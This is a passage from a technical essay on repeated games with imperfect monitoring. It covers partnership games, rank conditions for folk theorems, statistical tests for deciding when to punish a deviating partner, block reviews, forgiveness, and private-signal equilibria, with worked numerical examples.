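*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that agents may be unable to get close to full efficiency, however patient they are and whatever strategies they use. In the game, two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1 that the other can't see. Their project either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and effort a reduces the payoff of the partner who makes it by k·a².

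When k = 2.8, each partner in a one-off game chooses an effort of about 0.18 and expects a payoff of 0.27. If they could commit to the best equal arrangement, each would choose an effort of about 0.36 and expect a payoff of 0.36. Radner and colleagues prove that in the repeated game, no equilibrium gives the partners an average payoff above 0.30, however close δ is to 1. This limit disappears if the partners do not discount the future at all.

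Under the best strategy, the partners never punish by mistake. Each puts in an effort of 0.5, which is more than the project is worth to them but makes success certain, so a single failure proves that someone shirked. After a failure, they go back forever to the low effort they would choose if they worked together only once.

A patient pair can come close to full efficiency, however, when only one side's actions are hidden, as when an owner can't observe a manager but the manager can see everything the owner does. Radner and colleagues explain that an agent whose actions are hidden must receive more than its average payoff after a good outcome, to make up for receiving less after a bad one. If both agents' actions are hidden, a good outcome must raise both payoffs above their averages, so those averages must be lower than what the agents could jointly achieve. If only the manager's actions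 are hidden, the manager's reward can come out of the owner's share.

### Signals that show who deviated

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended this idea to games in which every agent's actions are hidden. If the signals distinguish one agent's deviations from another's, the agents can shift future payoffs from the likely culprit to someone else. A mistaken punishment then redistributes value instead of destroying it.

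Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has its own public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if that agent cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. The two signals are independent. Wolitzky first considers agents that can also pay each other. An agent whose signal is bad pays the other 2.5 points, and refusing to pay ends cooperation. Defecting raises an agent's chance of having to pay from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises its average payment by 1 point and cancels the gain from defecting. When both cooperate, each agent pays and receives an average of 0.25 points per round, so each earns the full 3.

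This does not work with the shared signal. If A had to pay B 2.5 points after every bad signal, A would have no reason to defect. But B would gain 1 point from defecting and another point from the extra payments.

Without money, the agents can settle debts through future play. To repay B, A can cooperate in a round where B is allowed to defect. A loses 3 points and B gains only 1, so settling every debt separately would waste points. But many debts cancel out, since B's signal is as likely to be bad as A's. The agents can keep a running account of promised future payoffs and settle only large imbalances.

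The proof sets a target slightly below full efficiency, say 2.95 for each agent, and draws a small circle around it that contains only feasible payoffs. After each signal, the agents move the promised payoffs along the edge of the circle, raising one agent's and lowering the other's. One round has weight 1−δ, so the moves need only be about that large. A straight step of this length along the tangent ends outside the circle by a distance proportional to (1−δ)², which for patient agents is tiny even relative to the weight of a single round. The agents therefore lose almost nothing by staying inside the circle.

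The agents cannot average a payoff of exactly 3 each. Levin points out that they would have to cooperate in every round, after every possible signal. A bad signal would then have no consequences, so each agent would gain by defecting.

The theorem needs two conditions on the signals. Individual full rank requires that each agent's actions are statistically distinguishable. For agent i, write the probabilities π(y|aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) in a matrix Pᵢ, with one row for each of its actions aᵢ and one column for each signal y, while the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed. The rows must be linearly independent:

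rank(Pᵢ) = |Aᵢ|,

where |Aᵢ| is the number of actions agent i has. No action can then be disguised as a mixture of the others.

Pairwise full rank requires that the signals also distinguish agent i's deviations from agent j's. If Pᵢⱼ is the matrix Pᵢ placed on top of Pⱼ, the condition is

rank(Pᵢⱼ) = |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1.

We subtract one because both matrices contain the probabilities that result when nobody deviates. In Levin's statement of the theorem, individual full rank must hold whatever the other agents do, and each pair of agents must have some combination of actions at which pairwise full rank holds. Each agent's payoff must also be able to vary independently of the others'. The folk theorem then holds for all payoffs except those on the edge of the feasible set.

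The two agents in the example have two actions each, so the required rank is 3. With the shared signal, the matrix has only two columns and its rank is at most 2. With separate signals, there are four possible outcomes (A's signal comes first):

| | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Only A defects** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
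| **Only B defects** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These three rows are linearly independent, so the condition holds. The number of possible signals is often the limiting factor. According to *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), a blog post that summarises the theorem, nearly all games have a suitable combination of actions once there are at least as many signals as any two agents have actions between them. The post also quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's view that Radner and colleagues' example is inefficient because it has so few public outcomes. (Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one of the 1994 paper's lemmas. The lemma was correct, and the authors published a new proof in an *Erratum*.)

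Another difficulty is that agents may have to tune the rewards precisely to δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that must remain in equilibrium for every δ close enough to 1, which rules out such tuning. A folk theorem still holds in the special case where each agent's actions affect only its own independent signal, individual full rank holds, and all agents see a public random draw.

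### Can the others always find the deviator?

The rank conditions concern probabilities, but agents may find it hard to agree on who deviated even without random noise. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) studies games in which the actions determine what each agent observes, but different actions can produce the same observation. The others can punish a deviator together only once its identity is common knowledge among them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

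Berwanger and Ramanujam give one example of a network of computers that can each either beep or stay silent in every round. A silent computer can tell whether at least one of its neighbours beeped, but not which one or how many. They observe that detecting a deviation requires at least two witnesses, and that the news must reach every other computer along at least two separate paths. With only one witness, the other computers could not tell whether the accused had deviated or the witness had made a false report. Detection is therefore impossible if removing a single computer would split the network in two.

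Berwanger and Ramanujam prove that if the state of the game can also be hidden, no algorithm can take the description of any such game and decide whether the agents have a strategy that always exposes a deviator. Their proof uses a game with two suspects, X and Y. When one of them deviates, the other two agents cannot tell which one it was unless they steer the game into a particular set of states. To do so, they have to coordinate while each sees only part of what is happening, and computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide in every case whether this is possible. The answer can still be found for many individual games.

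If all agents know the state and only the actions are hidden, an algorithm can construct a detection strategy whenever one exists. This covers ordinary repeated games, which have only one state. The algorithm keeps track of which suspects each agent still considers possible, which it can do because the list of suspects is finite and the agents' uncertainty about it can only shrink.

### How much does patience help?

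The folk theorems above take a fixed signal and let patience grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary. They prove that in any equilibrium, for any agent and any way of deviating,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is what the agent would gain in a single round by deviating, averaged over the course of the game. The payoff variance measures how much the agent's payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. Detectability measures how strongly the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If a′ stands for the actions after the deviation, it is

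χ² = Σ π(y|a)·[(π(y|a) − π(y|a′))/π(y|a)]².

When the shared signal is good with probability 0.9 under cooperation and 0.5 after a defection, detectability is 0.9·(0.4/0.9)² + 0.1·(0.4/0.1)², or about 1.78. Nearly all of this comes from the bad signal, which is rare under cooperation and five times as likely after a defection. If defection lowered the probability of a good signal only to 0.8, detectability would be about 0.11.

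The reasoning behind the bound is that an agent cooperates only if its actions affect the signals and the signals affect its future payoff. Promised differences in future payoffs must become actual differences, and because of discounting this has to happen fairly soon. The bound holds for both public and private monitoring because Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for an imaginary mediator who sees every signal and privately recommends actions, and no other way of distributing the same signals can support more cooperation.

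*Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an intuition for the square root. Suppose the agents collect signals for T rounds and punish if too many are bad. T cannot be much larger than 1/(1−δ), or the punishment would come too late to matter. Over T rounds, the number of bad signals varies randomly by about √T, so a single defection changes whether the agents punish with probability of only about 1/√T. The punishment can be worth about T rounds of payoffs, so the deterrent against a single defection is proportional to √T. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agents' horizon becomes a hundred times longer, but the deterrent becomes only about ten times stronger.

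Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when only one agent defects. Each agent has its own signal, which matches its action with probability π. The agents' average payoff cannot exceed

1 − (1/5)·((1−δ)/δ)·π(1−π)/(2π−1)²,

or 1/2 if that is larger. With signals that are right 60% of the time and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.87. With signals that are right 51% of the time, the agents need a δ of about 0.999 for the same limit. The signal's advantage over a coin toss has shrunk to a tenth, and the agents' horizon has to be about a hundred times longer to compensate.

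Whether agents can cooperate therefore depends on the ratio χ²/(1−δ). If it is very small, agents behave almost as they would in a one-off game, however patient they are. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for cases where the ratio is large enough, each agent has its own independent public signal, and no signal is extremely rare. There is a wide gap between these results. In a version of their prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, agents can earn 0.9 each only if the ratio is at least 2, but the proof that they can requires a ratio of about 340.

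δ is often close to 1 because rounds are short. Agents that can act every minute barely discount the next round, but they also learn little in a minute. Wolitzky, following Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), shows that the effect of shorter rounds depends on the kind of news agents receive. Suppose two agents run a plant that has 0.1 accidents a week on average if both are careful and 0.5 if one is careless. With the payoffs of the earlier example, symmetric strategies can still bring them close to 2.75 per round as the rounds become very short.

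Now suppose the agents run a laboratory that makes 0.5 discoveries a week if both work and 0.1 if one shirks. If the rounds are short enough, symmetric strategies cannot sustain any cooperation, even between very patient agents. A minute without a discovery is almost certain whether or not one of them shirks, so it is useless as a reason to punish. A discovery is good evidence of effort, but the agents cannot reward it because they are already receiving the best payoff that symmetric strategies allow. They do better if they can change their behaviour only once every four weeks. The chance of at least one discovery in four weeks is 86% if both work and 33% if one shirks, and by Wolitzky's formula they can again earn about 2.75 per round.

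## How much evidence should trigger punishment?

An agent that punishes at the first bad sign will often punish a partner that cooperated. Waiting for more evidence makes this mistake less common but lets a cheat keep its gains for longer. Statisticians face the same tradeoff when they test a hypothesis, here "my partner is keeping the agreement". A false punishment is a Type I error (rejecting the hypothesis when it is true), and a missed detection is a Type II error (failing to reject it when it is false).

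### Periodic reviews

Roy Radner based punishment on a statistical test in the early 1980s. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) found approximate equilibria in long relationships with a fixed end. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) studied relationships with no fixed end, between an owner and a manager whose effort the owner can't see. In each period a project succeeds or fails, and the probability of success equals the manager's effort. The manager dislikes risk, so the efficient wage is fixed, but in a one-off relationship a fixed wage gives the manager no reason to work.

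Under Radner's review strategy, the owner pays the fixed wage for R periods regardless of results, then counts the successes. A manager who makes the agreed effort a can expect R·a successes. The owner accepts any total of at least R·a − B, where B is a margin for bad luck. If the total is lower, both act as they would in a one-off interaction for M periods, and then a new review starts.

Random variation in the number of successes grows in proportion to √R, where R is the length of the review, so Radner lets the margin B grow faster than √R but more slowly than R. Suppose the agreed effort is 0.5 and B = R^0.6. A review of 100 periods then allows a shortfall of about 16 successes, and an honest manager fails about one review in a thousand. A review of 10,000 periods allows a shortfall of 251, which is only 2.5% of the periods, and an honest manager fails fewer than one review in three million.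 Longer reviews reduce both kinds of error, but they delay punishment, so they work only for patient agents. Radner proves that a sufficiently patient owner and manager can get as close as they like to the efficient payoffs.

The manager does not work steadily in this equilibrium. It can coast once it has reached the quota, and it has no reason to keep trying if the quota is out of reach. Radner allows for this by proving that a manager who follows its own interest earns at least as much as one who works in good faith, and can do so only by passing nearly every review. The owner is also tempted to stop paying a manager who has already met the quota, which the manager deters by itself threatening to go back to one-off behaviour.

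Radner suggests giving the manager a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall, but leaves open whether this scheme is the best possible. An owner could also keep the running total secret, so that the manager never knows when it is safe to slack off. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that such secrecy gains little when the signals distinguish deviations well enough. The remaining inefficiency then shrinks as the same power of 1−δ whether the signals are secret or everyone sees them.

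### A test after every round

Capitaine and colleagues' first test would suit the two programs on the shared data link, where A needs to check whether B is really yielding in half the rounds. A could run an ordinary test at the 5% level after every round, but each repetition would risk another false positive, and A would eventually wrongly flag any honest partner.

Instead, A keeps a running product. After each round it multiplies the product by

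(estimated probability of B's action) / (agreed probability of B's action).

The estimate uses only earlier rounds. If B has K actions to choose from and has taken one of them m times in n rounds, the estimate for that action is (m+1)/(n+K). Before the first round this gives 1/2 for each of B's two actions, so the first factor is always 1. If B sends in round one, the estimate for sending rises to 2/3. In round two, another send would then multiply the product by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and a yield would multiply it by 2/3. If B sends in each of the first nine rounds, the product reaches about 51.

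The product rarely grows if B is honest. Whatever A's estimates are, the average factor under honest play is the sum, over B's actions, of the agreed probability times the estimated probability divided by the agreed probability. The agreed probabilities cancel and the estimates add up to 1. The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching 40, it could stop there and expect to end with more than it started with, which is impossible with fair bets. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

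P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as an extension of Markov's inequality from one fixed time to all times at once. Statisticians call a non-negative process an e-process if its expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops. A can therefore check the product after every round without raising the risk of a false alarm above α.

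With N agents, Capitaine and colleagues keep one product for each agent and start punishment when any product reaches N/γ. Each honest agent has at most a γ/N chance of ever triggering punishment, so the chance that any of them does is at most γ. For two agents and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 40.

The true risk is lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact formula for the difference over a finite number of rounds. On the data link, one cause is that the product moves in jumps, so it lands at about 50 on average when it crosses 40. This reduces the risk of a false alarm about one honest agent from 2.5% to about 2%.

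### How long can a cheat continue?

Suppose B yields in only 30% of rounds. If A knew that a cheat would use exactly this rate, it could use 0.3 and 0.7 in place of its estimates. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. Each yield multiplies the product by 0.6 and each send multiplies it by 1.4. The logarithm of the product then rises on average by

0.3·ln(0.6) + 0.7·ln(1.4) ≈ 0.082

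per round. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. The logarithm of the threshold is 3.69, so A needs about 3.69/0.082, or 45, rounds.

No test with the same false-alarm risk would be quicker on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that if a test's false-alarm risk is at most α, the average number of rounds it needs is at least ln(1/α) divided by this divergence. Because the wait grows only logarithmically, cutting γ from 0.05 to 0.001 roughly doubles it, from 45 rounds to 92. With γ at 0.05, having ten agents instead of two would raise the threshold to 200 and the wait to 64 rounds.

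In practice, A does not know what rate a cheat would choose and has to learn it along the way. If B yields in exactly 30% of rounds, the product with estimated probabilities passes 40 after about 70 rounds (with 21 yields in 70 rounds, it is 43).

Capitaine and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average detection time that is much larger. For a deviation of size ε it is

10·ln(1/γ)/ε² + C·(1 + |ln w|)/ε⁵,

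where w is the smallest agreed probability and C is a constant. With two actions, the size of a deviation is simply the change in probability, here 0.2. The first term is then about 750 rounds. (It contains 1/γ although the rule uses N/γ. With 40 in place of 20, it would be about 920.) The paper gives no value for C, but even C = 1 would add another 5,300 rounds. The test itself is far better than its bound, and Capitaine and colleagues show that its missed-detection rate falls as fast as possible in the long run.

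The detection time determines how patient the agents must be. Scale payoffs so that they run from 0 to 1. Let v be an agent's agreed payoff, u its payoff during punishment, and ū the highest payoff it could get in any round. Let τ be the longest average detection time for any deviation of at least size ε. Capitaine and colleagues' theorem requires

δ^τ ≥ (ū − (1−γ)·v)/(ū − u).

(They write β for δ.) In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1/3 when γ = 0, so the condition reduces to the earlier one for cheating that goes unnoticed for n rounds, δⁿ ≥ 1/3. If the condition holds, each agent earns between (1−γ)·v and v, and none can gain more than ε + γ by switching to a different fixed mixed action.

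On the data link, the programs can punish by each sending in 75% of rounds, which is an equilibrium of the one-off game and earns each program 0. The right-hand side is then about 0.86, so δ must be at least 0.998 if detection takes 70 rounds and at least 0.9998 if it takes 750.

The theorem's guarantee is weak at these settings. The bound ε + γ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the link's payoffs range from −1 to 3, so the theorem allows a gain of one point per round, although B could gain only half a point by sending all the time. The proof is more informative. It shows that once the patience condition holds, a fixed deviation larger than ε gains nothing, and only deviations smaller than ε can be profitable.

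### Deviations too small to punish

The table shows how detection slows down as the deviation shrinks. The threshold is 40 throughout, and B yields at exactly the stated rate.

| B yields in | B's gain per round | Rounds to detection, rate known | Rounds to detection, rate estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 45 | 70 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 180 | 320 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 740 | 1,400 |
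| 49% | 0.01 | 18,000 | 44,000 |

Halving the deviation makes detection take at least four times as long. Estimating the rate adds a further delay that grows as the deviation shrinks. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any test that is not given the size of the deviation in advance must add some delay of this kind, though the best tests add less than this one.

Capitaine and colleagues therefore don't require small deviations to trigger punishment within any particular time. They justify this by proving that an agent whose action probabilities stay within ε of the agreed ones can gain at most ε per round. In an approximate equilibrium, agents ignore gains of that size.

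This argument covers only the deviator's gain, and its partner may lose more. On the data link, A loses two points for every point B gains. Smaller deviations also earn more in total because they take longer to detect. If B yields in 30% of rounds, it collects about 14 extra points before A detects the deviation, but if it yields in 49%, it collects about 440. An impatient agent would care little about points that arrive so slowly, but the theorem is about patient agents. A learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour towards higher payoffs may well find these gains, since its update rule does not exclude small ones.

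### Partners that change their behaviour

The detection times above assume that B cheats from the first round and always at the same rate. Capitaine and colleagues need this assumption for their theorem, because no test is good at detecting every pattern of deviation.

Suppose B is honest for the first thousand rounds. By then, A's product will typically have fallen to about 0.04, and A's estimate of B's yielding rate will be close to 50%. If B now starts to yield in only 30% of rounds, A needs about 350 rounds to notice instead of 70. After ten thousand honest rounds, it needs about 1,060. A's long memory protects an honest agent from false alarms, but it also delays the detection of an agent that turns dishonest later.

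B can do better still by tracking its own record. The log is public, so B can calculate the product too, sending when it is low and yielding whenever another send would raise it to 40. This limits B to about 58 extra sends in the first thousand rounds and about 200 in the first ten thousand, so its average gain shrinks over time, but B can keep deviating indefinitely without triggering punishment from A.

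The same weakness explains why the strategy is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. After a history that strongly supports B's innocence, B has a strong incentive to start cheating, although the strategy tells it to continue as agreed. Learning agents are likely to cause this problem even without planning to deceive, because their strategies change over time.

### Testing in blocks

Capitaine and colleagues' second scheme divides the game into blocks of L rounds. At the end of each block, the agents calculate how often each agent took each action, then add up the absolute differences between that agent's frequencies and the agreed probabilities. If the total for any agent reaches a threshold, they all punish forever. Otherwise, they discard the data and start the next block.

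This works against any pattern of deviation because the test limits what a deviator can gain in a block. To pass, B must yield in nearly half the rounds. B can still gain by sending a few extra times within the tolerance, and by sending early in the block and yielding later, so that the better payoffs come sooner. Both gains are small if the tolerance is small and the block is short compared with the agents' patience.

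Discarding old data also makes the scheme subgame-perfect, with a small exception, because B's past honesty earns it no credit in the next block. The exception arises when B has by chance sent so often within a block that it can no longer pass. Punishment is then certain, so B may as well send for the rest of the block, just as Radner's manager gives up on the quota. Capitaine and colleagues define a new equilibrium concept that requires good behaviour only after histories that are likely when everyone complies.

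Their formula for the block length is

L = (258·K²/ε²)·ln(126·K·N/ε²),

rounded up. For two actions, two agents and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.1 million rounds. The threshold is ε/16, so an agent passes only if it yields in between 49.7% and 50.3% of the block. The theorem also requires δ^L to lie between 1 − ε/16 and 1 − ε/32, which puts δ between 0.9999999944 and 0.9999999972. At one round per second, a block would last 13 days, and the agents would have to expect their relationship to last between about 6 and 11 years.

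The upper limit on patience is needed because honest agents can be punished by mistake, and the most patient agents lose the most from permanent punishment, as with grim trigger on a noisy signal. An honest agent has the same small chance of failing in every block, and Capitaine and colleagues prove that false punishment is eventually certain whenever the agreement involves randomising and the threshold is not too high. If δ is given, the agents can choose ε so that the condition on patience holds. With the continuous test, by contrast, honest agents have at least a 95% chance of never being punished.

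At the prescribed block length, this problem would almost never occur in practice. An honest agent would have to miss its expected number of yields by 6.6 standard deviations, and the chance of either agent doing so in a given block is less than one in ten billion. At 13 days per block, this would take hundreds of millions of years on average.

Much shorter blocks would work on the data link. Suppose the agents use blocks of 1,000 rounds, accept anything from 450 to 550 yields, and have a δ of 0.9999. At least one of two honest agents fails the test in 0.28% of blocks, or about once in 360,000 rounds, which lowers their average payoff from 0.5 to 0.487. B does best by sending in the first 550 rounds of each block and yielding in the other 450, which earns it about 0.555. Its gain of 0.07 points is under 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, a better guarantee than the theorem gives for blocks a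 thousand times longer. The number in the formula is huge because the proof uses generous approximations to cover every game.

However, both agents may send as often as the tolerance allows. If each sends at random in 55% of rounds, their messages collide more often and each earns 0.44 instead of 0.5. A tighter tolerance would prevent this, but it would either cause more false punishments or require longer blocks.

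### Would forgiveness help?

Radner's owner and manager start again after each penalty, and the agents in the block scheme could do the same. An agent that sends throughout a block of 1,000 rounds gains about 500 points, and it loses half a point in each round of punishment. Without discounting, one block of punishment would only just cancel the gain. Because the punishment comes later, discounting makes one block too weak, but two blocks are enough.

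The table compares permanent punishment with punishment for two blocks. It gives the average payoff per round when both agents are honest.

| δ | Permanent punishment | Punishment for two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.487 | 0.498 |
| 0.99999 | 0.39 | 0.497 |
| 0.999999 | 0.13 | 0.497 |

Forgiveness therefore removes the need for an upper limit on patience, as milder punishment did for agents that share a noisy public signal. Capitaine and colleagues do not prove a theorem for this version, but their argument for subgame perfection should carry over. The penalty lasts a fixed time whatever the agents do, both agents play an equilibrium of the one-off game during it, and the next block starts afresh.

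It does not make false punishment rarer. An honest pair is now falsely punished about once every 360,000 rounds for as long as the relationship lasts, instead of once and permanently. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a punishment does. Losing some bandwidth for 2,000 rounds does little harm to two programs, but a two-year ban for a statistical fluke can seriously harm an athlete. Capitaine and colleagues recommend the continuous test where fairness matters or the agents dislike risk.

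The agents could also add forgiveness to the continuous test by resetting every product to 1 after a penalty. After each reset, the chance of another false punishment would be at most 5%, so an honest pair could expect about 0.05 false punishments in total, however long the relationship lasts. But an agent with a long honest record could still cheat for a long time before the test detected it.

### What the agents must share

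Both tests compare B's behaviour with exact probabilities that the agents have agreed in advance. Suppose that, through a misunderstanding, B believes it should yield in 48% of rounds. B would fail the continuous test after about 10,000 rounds. The test with blocks of 1,000 rounds is more tolerant, but B would still fail it about once in 37 blocks. A slightly faulty random-number generator would have the same effect.

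Financial auditing, one of Capitaine and colleagues' examples, shows how hard this assumption is to meet. Auditors look for results that are statistically inconsistent with their expectations, which they derive from past trends or regression models. If the model is wrong, an honest firm can look suspicious, and Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms because it requires the stated probabilities to be correct.

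Agents that explore have to include exploration in the agreement. If they simply agree to cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, a single exploratory D makes the product infinite, because the agreement gives D a probability of zero. They could instead agree that each may play D in 5% of rounds, which is how often an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 plays D while it prefers to cooperate. A partner that defects in 15% of rounds would then trigger punishment after about 85 rounds. The agents would have to update the agreement whenever one of them changed its exploration rate, and an agent could use its allowed D's for deliberate defections without affecting the test.

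The agents must also apply the same test to the same data. Capitaine and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the history is public and that strategies depend only on that history. If A's log contains one more send by B than B's own log does, A's product may pass 40 while B's is still 35. A then starts punishing while B keeps to the agreement, and B soon concludes from its own test that A broke the agreement.

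## What happens when each agent sees something different?

Two agents with different logs can each conclude that the other broke the agreement. Under private monitoring, this can happen in any round. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with average payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. After every round, each agent receives a private signal about the other's action. The signal is right with probability 0.9, and the two agents' errors are independent.

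### Why trigger strategies unravel

Suppose A and B agree to cooperate in round one and to defect forever after a bad signal. A cooperates and receives a bad signal. B was certain to cooperate under the agreement, so A must conclude that the signal was an error. B's next move depends on B's own signal about A, which was good with probability 0.9. A therefore expects B to cooperate in round two with probability 0.9, whether A's own signal was good or bad.

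If A has the same expectations about B after either signal, it has no reason to act differently. If it prefers to cooperate after a good signal, it also prefers to cooperate after a bad one, since defecting would probably lead B to punish it. B can work this out, so it can defect in round one and gain a point at no risk. A can do the same, and the agreement collapses. A would carry out its threat to defect after a bad signal only if it were exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

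Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) point out in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that the problem remains no matter how precise private monitoring becomes. At 99.9% accuracy, A is even more certain that a bad signal was an error and that B is about to cooperate. If the signal were public, A would expect B to start punishing too, as Green and Porter's firms do.

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. According to *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000), he showed that agents who receive independent private signals and do not randomise must in general play an equilibrium of the one-off game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means they always defect.

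It matters whether the agents' errors are independent. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) shows that ordinary trigger strategies can work if errors tend to coincide. Suppose each signal is still wrong 10% of the time, but in half of those cases the other agent's signal is wrong too. After a bad signal, A thinks B is only 50% likely to keep cooperating, compared with 94% after a good one. A then has a reason to punish, because B may well be about to punish too.

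### Starting with some doubt

When signals are independent, agents can restore the threat of punishment if each one privately randomises at the start between grim trigger and defecting in every round, with a small chance of the latter. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, used this idea to construct the first nearly efficient equilibrium of this kind.

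Suppose B chooses permanent defection with probability 0.1 and grim trigger otherwise. If A receives a bad signal in round one, either B defected and the signal is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), or B cooperated and the signal is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). These are equally likely, so the probability A assigns to B being a permanent defector rises from 0.1 to 0.5. B will cooperate in round two only if it is playing grim trigger and received a good signal about A. The probability of this is 0.45 after A receives a bad signal and 0.89 after a good one, so A now has a reason to treat the signals differently.

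A's response also depends on δ. At δ = 0.45, A prefers grim trigger to permanent defection only if B is at least 88% likely to cooperate. A therefore cooperates after the good signal and punishes after the bad one. A is willing to randomise in round one as well only if it is indifferent, which requires B's initial probability of defection to be about 12% instead of 10%. Both agents then earn about 2.5 per round.

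More patient agents are too forgiving. At δ = 0.9, A prefers grim trigger whenever B is more than 19% likely to cooperate, so it ignores the bad signal and the threat fails again. Bhaskar and Obara describe two solutions. The agents can toss a public coin after every round and start afresh if it lands heads, which lowers the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.45 and keeps the payoff at 2.5. Without a public coin, they can split the rounds into seven separate games, with rounds 1, 8, 15 and so on forming the first game, and rounds 2, 9, 16 the second. The next round of the same game then has a weight of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

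The construction needs accurate signals to come close to full cooperation. At 90% accuracy, A can be at most about 89% sure that B will cooperate, even after an unbroken run of good signals, because B may have received a false bad signal in the last round. The initial doubt must be at least as large as this remaining doubt, or A would defect even after good signals. At 99% accuracy, a much smaller initial doubt is enough, and the agents can earn over 2.9.

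### Making beliefs irrelevant

In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999), agents do not need to guess what their partner saw. Agent B plays so that agent A earns the same from cooperating and defecting after every history. A is then willing to take either action whatever it believes, and can choose its own probabilities of cooperating so that B is indifferent too. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each agent's strategy remains optimal whatever it believes about the other's private history.

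In the prisoner's dilemma, a random version of tit-for-tat is enough. B cooperates with probability p after a good signal and with a lower probability q after a bad one. Cooperating costs A one point, whatever B does. It raises the chance that B receives a good signal from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes B more likely to cooperate in the next round by 0.8·(p−q). B's cooperation is worth 3 points to A. A is therefore indifferent if

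δ·0.8·(p−q)·3 = 1.

At δ = 0.9, p−q must be 0.46. If B always cooperates after a good signal, it must cooperate 54% of the time after a bad one. Economists call this strategy generous tit-for-tat. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the condition in a general form:

p − q = g / [δ·(1−2ε)·(1+g)].

Here ε is the probability that a signal is wrong, and g is the gain from defecting divided by how much more each agent gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In this example g is 1/2. The formula assumes that defecting brings the same gain whether or not the partner cooperates.

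| Signals that are right | Required p − q at δ = 0.9 | Highest payoff from this strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.38 | 2.99 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 2.88 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 2.25 |

B must retaliate more strongly when signals are less accurate, because B's reaction then depends less reliably on what A did. At δ = 0.9, if accuracy is below about 69%, even cooperating after every good signal and defecting after every bad one does not deter A from defecting.

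The payoffs in the last column equal 3 − ε/(1−2ε), regardless of δ. The loss comes from retaliation against cooperators, as it does for symmetric strategies under public monitoring. Ely and Välimäki prove a folk theorem for this game when agents are patient and signals are sufficiently accurate. But Ely and colleagues show that belief-free strategies are not flexible enough to support a folk theorem in most other games, even as the errors approach zero.

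### Reporting private signals

If the agents can communicate, they can publicly report their private signals and base punishments on these reports. In 1998, Olivier Compte proved folk theorems for such agents, as did Kandori and Matsushima.

The agents must have no reason to lie about the signals they see. Suppose that when B reports a bad signal about A, A loses points through less favourable future play. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.9, so a penalty of 1.25 points is enough to deter it. But B would report a bad signal every time if it received the points A lost, and would never report one if the punishment also hurt B, as mutual defection does. B will report honestly if its own payoff does not depend on its report. A group of three can arrange this by giving the lost points to the third agent. With only two agents, neither receives the points, which lowers a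 cooperating A's average payoff by 0.125 points per round, to 2.875.

Delayed reports reduce this waste. Suppose B reports only after every second round, and A pays a fine only if both signals were bad. If A cooperates in both rounds, it pays with probability 0.01. A single defection raises this to 0.09, so the fine must be 12.5 points. The expected fine is still 0.125 points, but it covers two rounds, so A's average payoff rises to about 2.94. B must keep its first signal secret until the second round is over, because if A knew the signal was good, it could defect in the second round without risking the fine. Each further round of delay multiplies the fine by ten, so only very patient agents can use long delays.

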